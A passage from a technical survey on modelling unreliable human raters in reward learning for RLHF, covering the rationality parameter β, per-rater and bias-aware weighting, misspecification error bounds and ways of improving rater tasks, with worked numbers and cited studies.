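If 73% of raters choose A over B, the best-fitting reward gap is 1 when β is 1 and 2 when β is 0.5. A lower β means raters miss differences more often, so the same majority implies a bigger difference. Halving the pair's weight while keeping β at 1 leaves the gap at 1, because it scales down the pair's whole loss without moving the minimum. The weight affects the fitted rewards only when other data about the same rewards conflict with this pair.

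In the table, rushed raters choose A over B 62% of the time. The developer estimates the gap either from these raters' labels alone or from their labels plus an equal number from unhurried raters. In the third column, haste only causes random error, and the unhurried raters choose A 73% of the time. In the last column, the answers are equally good and the unhurried raters split evenly, but rushed raters favour A because it is longer.

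| Treatment of the rushed labels | Rushed labels alone | With unhurried labels, true gap 1 | With unhurried labels, true gap 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, weight 1 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| β = 0.5, weight 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| β = 1, weight 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.16 |

Lowering β recovers the true gap if the errors are random and the developer has the right β. If the errors come from a bias, lowering the weight works slightly better than lowering β. Without any unhurried labels, lowering β doubles the bias.

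Lowering a label's β can increase its influence. During training, each label contributes a gradient of size β × (1 − predicted probability of the label) to the reward gap between the two answers. If the reward model already scores the chosen answer 4 points higher, the gradient is 0.018 with β = 1. With β = 0.5 it is 0.060, because the predicted probability is still only 88%. Keeping β = 1 and halving the label's weight instead reduces the gradient to 0.009.

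In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) changed the weight on each pair's loss. They used datasets in which several people judged each pair, and estimated both how often each annotator gives the right label and the most likely true preference for each pair. They then dropped the pairs that came out as ties and multiplied the loss for the rest by a weight that rises with agreement among reliable annotators. With their scaling constant at 1, the weight runs from 0.5 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous vote.

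On the MultiPref dataset, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 43.7% with ordinary direct preference optimisation to 46.6%. Most of the gain seems to come from the new labels. Without the weights the win rate was 45.4%, and with the weights but without the reliability estimates it was 42.5%, below the ordinary method. Also, 29% of pairs were ties under the new labels, compared with 12% under a simple vote, so the model trained on fewer doubtful pairs. Because the method infers reliability from agreement, it gives full weight to a mistake that all the annotators make.

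### One β for each type of feedback

People can teach a robot by comparing two of its routes, by demonstrating a route, or by stopping the robot partway. Some of these kinds of feedback are harder to give well than others, so Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) estimated a separate β for each in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They gave a person a known reward function, asked for feedback that fit it, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. They then used that β to learn an unknown reward function.

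In simulated grid worlds, they calibrated β on four known reward functions with five pieces of feedback for each, then learned a new reward function from five more. When the simulated person made many errors, the fitted β led to much better behaviour than the usual β of 1. It did about as well as the true β.

Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a rater once picks an option whose true reward is 2 lower than the alternative's. Under the true rewards, that label has a probability of 0.27 if β is 0.5, 0.12 if β is 1, and 0.00005 if β is 5. A learner that assumes a β of 5 will therefore nearly rule out the true rewards after one mistake. If the rater makes no mistakes, the true rewards remain among the best explanations at any β, and a low β only makes the learner less confident. The scale of β mattered in this study because the learner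 chose from 1,000 candidate reward functions and could not freely rescale them to offset a wrong β.

They also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped with people who neglected the future and people who attended only to the most intense moments, but not with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. For these optimists, the best β changed a lot from one reward function to another, so a value fitted on known rewards did not carry over. In some cases no β came close to reproducing their behaviour. Under extreme short-sightedness, the formula fitted well with a steady β, but many different reward functions explained the behaviour about equally well.

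Seven people then gave real comparisons and demonstrations for five known reward functions. The controls were slippery, which made demonstrating difficult. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β on four of the functions and tested it on the fifth. The fitted β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference to learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was largest when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request, because it could avoid the unreliable demonstrations.

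If a developer collects only comparisons, a single β for that type of feedback is a constant that the Bradley-Terry model can absorb into the scale of the rewards. The approach helps when a developer combines comparisons with other kinds of feedback. Calibration is also harder for chatbots than for a grid of coloured squares, because it is unclear how to get a rater to adopt a made-up standard for good advice. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to adopt a reward function they are given.

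### One β for each rater

In *Relatively Rational*, Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024) estimate each rater's β together with the rewards, without a known reward function. They assume that all raters value the options in the same way and differ only in how consistently they choose. Under this assumption, if one rater's log odds on two pairs are 2 and 1, and another's are 1 and 0.5, the first rater's β is twice the second's. The labels determine only this ratio, because doubling every reward and halving every β would leave the choice probabilities unchanged.

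The ratio of the raters' β values matters when they judge different pairs. Suppose one rater has a β of 2 and sees a gap of 0.6, so the log odds are 1.2, while another has a β of 0.5 and sees a gap of 1, so the log odds are 0.5. A fit that gives both raters a β of 1 doubles the smaller gap and halves the larger one, which ranks them in the wrong order. Yamagata and colleagues found that allowing for such differences gave better results when agents used the learned values as rewards.

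The gains on real labels can be small. Shejole and colleagues' joint estimate correctly ordered 79.21% of pairs, against 79.01% for Bradley-Terry, on 250,249 comparisons in which workers said which of two photographs showed the older person. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with a large age difference, which left less for the method to correct. On a smaller set of judgements about how hard passages were to read, accuracy rose from 68.04% to 69.59%. When they added simulated spammers to the photograph data, up to 44% of all workers, the Bradley-Terry ranking got much worse, while the methods that estimated a β for each worker held up well.

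Crowd-BT, an older method from 2013, did slightly better on the reading passages, at 70.02%. It assumes that each worker reverses the Bradley-Terry answer with a fixed probability. A worker who does this 20% of the time is right at most 80% of the time, however large the gap, whereas a worker with a β of 0.5 is right 92% of the time at a gap of 5 and more often at larger gaps. Crowd-BT therefore better describes someone who sometimes clicks without looking, while a low β better describes someone who looks but misses small differences.

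Both approaches can mistake an unusual opinion for carelessness. If two-thirds of raters prefer detailed answers and one-third prefer brief ones, a model with shared rewards will give the minority low or negative βs, even if those raters read every answer carefully. A developer who then discards or reverses their labels is settling a disagreement about values by majority vote.

### β from the difficulty of the comparison

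Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, adjust Bradley-Terry for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match what the annotator values. Singhal and colleagues estimate this from signs such as clicks and time spent, or from a model's prediction of how difficult the comparison is, according to Horter, Markham and colleagues, whose own method appears below. In a test where annotators were likely to give unreliable feedback, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual correctness than those from existing methods did.

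Suppose a factually correct answer has a reward 2 higher than an incorrect one, and that half the comparisons are easy to check (β = 1) and half are hard (β = 0.1). Raters choose the correct answer in 88% of the easy comparisons and 55% of the hard ones. The average is 72%, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the comparisons gives factual correctness a reward of 0.92. A model with the right βs gives it a reward of 2, so correctness counts for more relative to features that raters can always see, such as politeness.

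This relies on having enough easy comparisons. If the developer had only the hard ones, and raters chose the longer answer 62% of the time, a β of 0.1 with no default term would imply that length is worth 5. It also requires a good estimate of difficulty. Time spent is an ambiguous sign of difficulty, as the research on response times shows, and a language model may fail to predict that a comparison is hard because it misses the same flaw that raters miss.

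### β from a judgement of the chosen answer

In all these methods, β is the same whichever answer a rater picks. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let it depend on the choice. They ask a language model, acting as a judge, how likely it is that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. They then set

β = logistic(k × (θ − D)),

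where D is the judge's score from 0 to 1, θ (theta) is a threshold, and k controls how sharply β falls around it.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke such biases. A famous example describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a record of activism, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second option, which cannot be more likely than the first because everyone it covers is also a bank teller. A rater with statistical training might answer correctly. They want to give that answer full weight and discount the others, which a β based only on the question could not do.

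The larger of Horter and colleagues' two datasets has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They reduced each question to a choice between a correct answer and a biased one. They constructed the labels themselves, without raters, giving each question three labels that favoured the biased answer and one that favoured the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter language model against it.

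| System | Correct answers on the larger dataset |
|---|---|
| Language model before this training | 42.4% |
| Trained with a fixed or random β | about 1.7% |
| Trained with β from the judge | 67.6% |

All four fixed values of β (0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1) failed in the same way. A constant β changes the scale of the rewards but not their order, so the biased answer still received a higher reward. Reinforcement learning then turned a three-to-one majority into a nearly unanimous one. A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% with the judge's βs. Training on the larger dataset did not significantly change the first model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

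On the smaller dataset, with 205 questions, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for the fixed βs. Its lead of 8.3 percentage points over the untrained model was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions. The model trained on this dataset also did better than the untrained model on the larger dataset's questions about anchoring (relying too much on the first information one receives), answering 44.3% correctly compared with 37.7%.

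The results depended on how well the judge detected each bias. On the larger dataset, it identified the biased answer in 82.2% of validation pairs. For each of the 21 biases it detected more than 85% of the time, results were more than 80 percentage points better than with a fixed β. For the four it detected less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one point. Horter and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that a poor judge did not make results worse than the baseline, but the baseline was 1.7%, so they could not have become much worse. For those four biases, the finished model was probably much worse than the starting model.

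The method also needed some examples with known answers. For each bias, Horter and colleagues used 20 annotated examples to check whether the judge's scores ran in the right direction, and reversed them where they were consistently wrong. They chose k and θ by how well the resulting model separated correct from biased answers on validation data. For the larger dataset they used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, so β falls from 0.998 at a score of 0.2 to 0.002 at a score of 0.6. With values this extreme, lowering β has almost the same effect as lowering the label's weight, because either one practically deletes the label.

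### When most labels on a pair are wrong

Suppose a pair of answers has several labels, each with its own non-negative β, and no other data affect the pair's rewards. When the gap between the two rewards is zero, each label contributes a gradient of size β/2 towards the answer it favours. The loss has a single minimum, so the answer whose labels have the larger total β gets the higher fitted reward.

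If all the labels on a pair share one β, the majority wins at any β above zero, and at zero the labels have no effect. With one β per rater, a careful minority can win. For example, one correct label with a β of 1 outweighs three wrong labels with a β of 0.2 each, which total 0.6. With Horter and colleagues' three-to-one labels, the correct answer wins if its β is more than three times that of the biased answer.

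| Method | What β depends on | Source of the estimate | Can one correct label outweigh three wrong ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | Type of feedback | Feedback on known rewards | No |
| Yamagata and colleagues | Rater | The same rater's other labels | Yes, if the wrong raters are less consistent elsewhere |
| Singhal and colleagues | Difficulty of the comparison | Time, clicks or a model's prediction | No |
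| Horter and colleagues | Comparison and chosen answer | A language-model judge | Yes, if the judge recognises the bias |

A β based on difficulty can still help indirectly. If it is low on hard pairs, where most raters are wrong, the reward model can learn from the easy pairs and apply what it learns to the hard ones. Horter and colleagues tried a β based only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, and accuracy on their smaller dataset was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β. But every question in that dataset was hard in this sense and had mostly wrong labels, so there were no easy pairs to learn from. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary preference data, which contain many comparisons that raters get right.

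If β depends on the chosen answer, the probabilities of the two possible choices can fail to add up to 1. Suppose the judge's scores lead to a β of 1 for the correct answer and 0.1 for the biased one. With three biased labels and one correct label, the fitted gap is 1.64 in favour of the correct answer. The formula then gives the correct answer a probability of 0.84 and the biased answer a probability of 0.46, which add up to 1.30. The formula therefore no longer models how raters choose, but it works as a rule for how much to trust each label after seeing it.

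One can describe such raters consistently by adding a default term. With a gap of 1.64 and a β of 1, a default of 2.74 towards the biased answer reproduces the 25% share of correct labels in the data. Xu, Ye and colleagues instead add to Bradley-Terry a probability, which can differ between comparisons, that some outside influence reverses the label. If the gap is 2 and the chance of reversal is 80%, raters choose the better answer 27% of the time.

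Both versions still need outside information. If labels favour one answer 73% of the time, that answer could be the better one with a 20% chance of each label being reversed, or the worse one with an 80% chance. The labels alone can't distinguish these cases. In Horter and colleagues' experiment, the judge provided the information needed to do so.

### What the human labels contribute

Each question in that experiment had one correct and one biased answer, so a judge that could identify the biased answer could also identify the correct one. The constructed labels included votes for both. The method practically deleted the labels that conflicted with the judge's choices, leaving those that agreed with them.

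The results with other mixtures of labels support this reading. An equal mix of correct and biased labels carries no information about which answer is better. The model trained on that mix was right 82.7% of the time, almost the same as the judge's own 82.2%, so the labels added nothing useful to the judge's verdicts. Accuracy fell to 67.6% with three biased labels for each correct one, and to 53.5% with five.

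Horter and colleagues compared their method only with the untrained model and with fixed or random βs, not with a reward model trained on the judge's verdicts alone. They therefore do not show that combining human labels with a judge is better than using the judge alone. They did add noise to the judge's scores until it was right only 57% of the time, and calculated that the βs still favoured the correct answer on balance. But they did not train new models with the noisy scores, and a slight advantage in β would not overcome a three-to-one majority.

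Human labels could contribute much more in ordinary data. Most comparisons of chatbot answers don't involve a recognised bias, and the judge would ideally leave those labels at full strength, so that raters decide questions of taste, tone and usefulness. The scoring used on the larger dataset would weaken these labels, because the judge had to choose which of two answers was more biased. If it rated them equally, each would score 0.5, and whichever one the rater chose would get a β of only 0.05. A practical version would need a judge that can mark both answers as unbiased.

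Horter and colleagues recognise that the method risks paternalism, because a language model overrules people's stated preferences. They reply that the method reinterprets choices only in situations where a long record of psychological experiments shows that people choose less rationally. They add that AI systems should not adopt people's effort-saving mental shortcuts without scrutiny, because those people may accept the systems' answers with little questioning.

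The reply is convincing for the Linda problem, where a rater who made the mistake would probably accept the correction once someone explained it. It is weaker for biases that depend on what a person values. The datasets include the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue something because of what one has already put into it. A rater who prefers advice to finish a half-written novel might be committing this fallacy, or might simply care about finishing things. The psychological experiments show that the fallacy is common, but not which explanation fits this rater. Here the judge's βs would replace the rater's deliberative reward with the judge's opinion of it, unless the developer asks the rater.

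## What a wrong rater model costs

No model of a rater is exactly right, so it matters how much harm a wrong one does. Partial improvements to the model help if small mistakes about raters cause only small mistakes in the learned reward, but they offer little protection if small mistakes can ruin it. Most research on this question concerns demonstrations, where a learner watches someone act and infers what they want. Researchers usually simulate the demonstrator so that they know the true reward and can check what the learner infers.

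### How reward errors grow with model errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study a learner that assumes a formula for how people act and chooses the reward parameters that make the recorded actions most probable. They measure the error in the formula by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of

log(true probability of the action / probability under the model)

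over the actions the person takes. It is zero if the model is exactly right. If someone chooses A over B 62% of the time and the model predicts 73%, the divergence is 0.028.

When actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, an arbitrarily small error in the rater model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1. They want low numbers but are also oddly drawn to a tiny interval next to 1, and the only recorded choice falls inside it. A learner that doesn't know about this attraction will infer that they want high numbers. Because the interval is tiny, the model error is small, even in the worst case over all situations and all possible rewards.

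Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to coincide with the recorded actions and leave almost identical actions unaffected. They prove a more encouraging result under two assumptions. One is that the data identify a single best set of reward parameters. The other, called strong log-concavity, is that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least some amount c as the reward parameters change. Then, on average over datasets,

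squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × model error.

Here the model error is averaged over the situations the person encounters, under their true reward. The bound is on the squared reward error, so cutting the model error to a quarter halves the largest possible reward error.

Log-concavity rules out actions that become less attractive as a reward rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found that it fails even in a simple grid, where moving up from the centre is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Assuming a single best answer is more restrictive. Hong and colleagues do so to separate identifiability from model error, but labels from unevenly attentive raters often violate this assumption.

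They also bound the model error for two biases, a wrong belief about what actions do and a tendency to undervalue the future. These bounds can be very loose. Their grid experiments have five actions, rewards of up to 3, and a true discount factor of 0.98. For a person who behaves as if it were 0.90, the formula gives an upper limit of 1,200 on the model error. It shows that the error disappears as the bias does, but gives no useful estimate of its size.

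In experiments with three grid worlds, simulated people could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 3. Some underestimated their 30% chance of slipping, and others undervalued future rewards. In a Lunar Lander game, the learner had to infer where a simulated pilot wanted to land. Some pilots misjudged the thrusters, and others had not finished learning to fly. In every case, small errors in the learner's model of the person led to only small errors in the reward it inferred.

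Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten real people, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. They trained a program to imitate these people and treated it as the true human. As they moved the learner's model from near-perfect flying towards the imitation, the inferred landing site became more accurate. This supports the theory for the mix of errors that people naturally make. However, the final model was exactly right because it was the same program that stood in for the human, and the learner had only one number to infer.

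### The short-sighted demonstrator

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that irrational people can reveal more about their goals than rational ones, provided the learner knows how they are irrational.

One of their examples is a small grid with a hole and two rewards. The larger reward is worth 4, and the learner must infer whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0. A rational agent takes a detour around the hole to the larger reward in both cases, so the learner cannot infer the smaller reward's value from its behavior. A short-sighted agent that plans only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth 0. A learner that models this short planning horizon can therefore infer the smaller reward's value from where the agent goes.

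The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. The table shows how well the learner identified the right one when it knew how far ahead the driver planned. A learner with no data would give each function a probability of 25%, which gives a log loss of 1.39.

| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.69 | 50% |
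| 5 steps | 0.82 | 44% |
| 7 steps | 1.38 | 25% |

Drivers with the longest horizon merged similarly whatever their reward. Those with shorter horizons drove off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed their preferences.

Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, an illusion of control and Boltzmann noise, in small random environments. With enough data, the learner could learn more from some setting of each kind than from perfect rationality, except when the irrationality was a distorted perception of gains and losses. They picked the best setting for each kind, so the result shows what is possible rather than how a typical human bias would affect learning.

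The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. If the short-sighted agent sees only the nearer reward and walks to it, a learner that assumes Boltzmann noise around far-sighted planning will conclude that the nearer reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one. In both the random environments and the driving task, wrongly assuming Boltzmann noise did much more damage than the irrationality itself. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour.

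The learner's model did not have to be exact. A learner that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong degree often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. So did a learner that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a steep discount on the future.

A similar case arises in comparisons when a rater reads only the first half of each answer. The labels are clean evidence about first halves, because errors later in the text don't affect them. A learner that models this can use the labels as evidence about first halves only and get its evidence about second halves elsewhere. A Bradley-Terry fit would instead assign no penalty to errors in the second half.

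### Wrong beliefs about the options

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging catches the eye, and doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper prefers bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

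In one set of tests, simulated people demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. Each person picked the best route from one set, while the learner assumed they were choosing from a different set. The median loss from this mistake was zero for every kind of mismatch. If the learner is as likely to assume too many options as too few, and the person would choose the same route from either set, the losses cancel out on average.

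The worst results came when the person couldn't take the best route and the learner didn't know about some of the routes the person could take. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the learner knew all the person's routes but wrongly added others. The largest loss was 24.7. In one such case, the person had two bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The learner assumed that shorter routes with less lava were available, so the person seemed to have picked the worst one. The learner inferred that the person liked lava and long walks, when in fact the person disliked both.

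Freedman and colleagues point out that the options in a comparison are the two on the screen. This removes the problem only if raters look at both. Suppose the better answer comes second, with a reward gap of 1, and 40% of raters read only the first answer and choose it. The rest follow Bradley-Terry. The better answer wins only 44% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry fit puts its reward 0.25 below the other's. If the software shuffles the order, the better answer wins 64% of the time, so the fit ranks the answers correctly but underestimates the gap.

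### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid choosing a rater model. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, then inferred the reward that would lead such a planner to the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that this is impossible without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner knows the true reward for some tasks, or that people are close to optimal.

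The method was tested on 12 simulated people in grid worlds. Six chose their actions without random error. One of these was optimal, and five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The other six were noisy versions of the same people. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward, averaged over each group of six.

| Learner | People without noise | People with noise |
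|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes no errors | 87% | 47% |
| Neural planner, assumes Boltzmann noise | 75% | 85% |
| Neural planner, learned with some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Neural planner, learned from a near-optimal starting point | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes no errors | 96% | 48% |

Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming a fixed model with the same neural planner. When no rewards were known, the agent earned almost nothing without the starting point.

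Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural planner's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their figures support this for people who made no random errors. An exact planner that wrongly assumed perfect rationality beat the learned planners for all five biased people in that group. But it failed badly with most of the people who did make random errors, and learning the bias worked far better for them. Allowing for random error mattered more in these tests than identifying the bias, and Bradley-Terry already allows for random error.

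A reward model for comparisons doesn't have to simulate planning, so it avoids this source of inaccuracy. It still needs something to replace the assumptions. Developers could supply comparisons with trusted answers in place of tasks with known rewards, but raters' biases may vary by subject. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that even for demonstrations, the same bias across many tasks is a strong assumption.

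### Applying the error bound to comparisons

Hong and colleagues' discouraging example cannot occur within a single comparison, because it requires a continuous range of actions, where a quirk may barely affect the average model error. A comparison has only two possible labels, so if the average error on a pair is small, the predicted choice rate must be close to the true one.

Their encouraging result also holds here. With unlimited labels, fitting finds the rewards that minimise the divergence between the model and the raters. If the divergence curves upwards by at least c, moving from the fitted rewards to the true ones, a distance d away, increases it by at least c × d² / 2. Since a divergence is never negative, this increase is at most the divergence at the true rewards, which is the model error. Therefore d² is at most (2 / c) × model error. Only the learner's model has to be log-concave,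 so the raters can behave in any way.

For one pair under Bradley-Terry, the curvature is P × (1 − P), where P is the predicted choice probability. If reward gaps lie between −2 and 2, c is at least 0.105, and the squared error is at most 19 times the model error. The table applies this to three kinds of rater. In the last row, the better answer is shorter, and a length bias lowers its log odds of being chosen by 0.2.

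| Rater | True gap | Rate of choosing the better answer | Rate predicted from the true gap | Model error | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried (β = 0.5) | 1 | 62% | 73% | 0.028 | 0.5 |
| Misses a hidden flaw (β = 0.1) | 2 | 55% | 88% | 0.34 | 0.2 |
| Slight length bias (η = −0.2) | 0.1 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 0.005 | −0.1 |

The bound holds in all three cases, but only the smallest model error reverses the order. A guarantee of small reward error therefore doesn't ensure that close pairs are ranked correctly.

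The average error can also be small when errors on rare comparisons are large. If 1% of comparisons contain a hidden flaw like the one in the second row, and Bradley-Terry describes the rest correctly, the average model error is only 0.0034. Yet the reward model's penalty for the flaw is ten times too small. The bound allows this because c becomes very small when so few comparisons provide evidence about the flaw. Further training may make such flaws more common, because the reward model barely penalises them.

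Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, fitting it finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to their choice probabilities in average KL divergence. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data.

They also show that Bradley-Terry fits perfectly whenever the winning and losing answers to a prompt are drawn independently. Developers can create such data without any rater by taking every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of its frequency among winners divided by its frequency among losers. If the strong model uses a stock phrase three times as often as the weak one, and the two are otherwise alike, answers containing the phrase get a reward of log 3, or about 1.1, whether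 or not anyone likes it.

The curvature c is also small when raters nearly always agree, so labels give little information about the size of large gaps. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show how this affects predictions for other pairs. Suppose A beats C in 99% of labels and C beats B in 2%. Two training runs learn slightly different probabilities that A beats C, 98.01% and 99.99%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first run predicts that A beats B 50% of the time and the second predicts 99.5% (the paper gives 96%).

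Carelessness matters most in this situation. If A beats C in 99% of labels, the log odds are 4.6. But if 2% of labels are random clicks, half of them go to C, which accounts for every vote C received, so any large true gap would fit the data. Allowing for careless clicks in the rater model hardly changes the predicted label for A against C, but it can change whether A or B ranks first.

### When a correct ranking is enough

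These errors matter much less if, as Sun and colleagues argue, a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, a property they call order consistency. They assume that the chance of a correct label never falls below one half and rises with the reward gap, but they don't assume a logistic curve. Under these assumptions, Bradley-Terry is one of several methods that can recover the order.

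One alternative to Bradley-Terry is a classifier that looks at one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. In a test of both methods, simulated annotators labelled the comparisons, and existing reward models served as the truth. Each learned reward model then had to pick the best of 500 answers. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better with noisier labels.

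The simulated annotators in these tests followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the method that the classifiers beat had the correct rater model. This shows that a better rater model doesn't guarantee a better reward model when data are limited. But the tests included no hidden flaws or length bias, so they don't show how well either method works when raters save effort.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a model will mostly agree with the true order if it agrees closely enough with noisy labels, but their proof requires agreement above 85%. If raters are right only 75% of the time, no model can reach 85% agreement with new labels, so the guarantee doesn't apply to many human datasets.

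There is a simpler reason to expect the right order under their assumption. If A is better than B, then A does at least as well as B against every third answer and wins at least half of its comparisons with B, so its average win rate is at least as high as B's. When all pairs are equally common, Bradley-Terry ranks answers by average win rate, so it cannot rank B above A. This argument applies to raters who are uniformly hurried, who click at random at a constant rate, or whose errors follow a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

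The argument fails when sensitivity varies between pairs with the same gap. In the earlier three-option example, Bradley-Terry ranks B first even though the majority label is correct for every pair. A classifier that predicts how often each answer wins would make the same mistake. A method that directly maximised agreement with the labels would rank A first, because that order matches 69% of labels and the Bradley-Terry order matches 63%. A developer could detect this particular error on held-out labels if those labels covered all three pairs.

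No such method helps if the majority is wrong, as it can be when raters share a length bias.

A learned reward that ranks answers correctly is enough for picking the best of several answers, but not for training that limits how far the policy can move from the original model. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that the best policy under such a limit depends on the relative sizes of the reward gaps, though not on their overall scale.

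Suppose three answers are equally likely before training and have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. For a certain limit on how far training can move the system from that starting point, the best policy gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, for an average true reward of 1.58. If the learned rewards are 2, 1.9 and 0, they still rank the answers correctly, but training to the same limit gives probabilities of 51%, 45% and 4%, and the average true reward falls to 1.47.

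Kallus's methods estimate the curve and the policy together from the data instead of assuming that the curve is logistic. This is possible because gaps add up. If A is as far ahead of B as B is of C, the choice rate for A over C shows how raters respond to a gap twice as large. Experiments with artificial data and a public preference dataset illustrated that the methods are robust to a wrong curve. However, they assume that one curve applies to every comparison. They would therefore correct for normal instead of logistic errors, but not for a flaw that is hard to see in some pairs and obvious in others.

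Some uses of comparisons don't require a reward. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) considers how often the best of several answers would beat an ordinary one. Developers can estimate this win rate from the probability that raters prefer one answer to another, without assuming Bradley-Terry. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) warns that estimating a policy's value from fitted Bradley-Terry scores can give a biased result when raters don't follow the model. But even a win rate estimated without a rater model measures what raters chose, not their deliberative reward.

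## Improving the comparisons instead of the rater model

A model of raters' errors cannot recover information that the raters never took in. A developer can instead keep the Bradley-Terry model and change the rater's task so that people behave more as the model assumes. In the log-odds equation, this means raising the sensitivity β, making it more even across comparisons, and bringing the default term η closer to zero. A developer can also change what raters compare.

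### Teaching raters to follow a model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox, Booth and Stone tested whether people can learn to judge segments by a chosen quantity, either partial return (the reward earned within a segment) or regret (the shortfall from the best possible choices). They reused the delivery-van game from the regret model research and, as in the original experiment, taught everyone the game's rewards beforehand.

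The experiments tested three changes to the comparison task. The first displayed each segment's partial return or regret, without telling people to use it. The second taught people to calculate one of these quantities, gave them feedback on 12 practice pairs, and then asked which segment scored higher on it. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

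In the first of two follow-up studies, people trained on the delivery game and then judged a spaceship game with different rewards. The second tested new wording in a version of the delivery game where tunnels send the van to a random place. In that version, regret reflects the decision to enter a tunnel, while a third quantity, the change in expected return, also reflects where the van comes out.

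| Change to the task | Target | People (changed task, ordinary task) | Fit of labels to the target model | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed numbers | Partial return | 39, 42 | Better (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Displayed numbers | Regret | 43, 42 | Better (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | Better (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | Better (p < 0.01) | Better |
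| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Better (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | No clear difference | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9, 9 | Slightly better (p < 0.05) | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | Slightly better, not significant | Better |
| New question, random outcomes | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | Slightly better, not significant | Better |
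| New question, random outcomes | Regret | 10, 10 | Slightly better, not significant | Mixed |

The last column shows how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged this from graphs, without a significance test. The p-values are probably too low for the smaller studies because they come from comparing individual labels. Each person gave about 50 labels, so one unusual person in a group of ten can shift a tenth of the data.

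Displaying the numbers is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate them would already have the reward function. Training the raters and rewording the question can be used even when the true reward is unknown. Training requires a practice game with known rewards, but the spaceship study suggests that this game can differ from the real task.

Labels that fit the rater model better do not always produce better rewards. People trained to judge by partial return did so closely, yet the rewards learned from their labels were worse than those learned from untrained people's labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the weakness described earlier, that labels based on partial return contain little information about a constant added to every step's reward. Raters who ignore the instructions and consider how the van is likely to do later supply some of that information.

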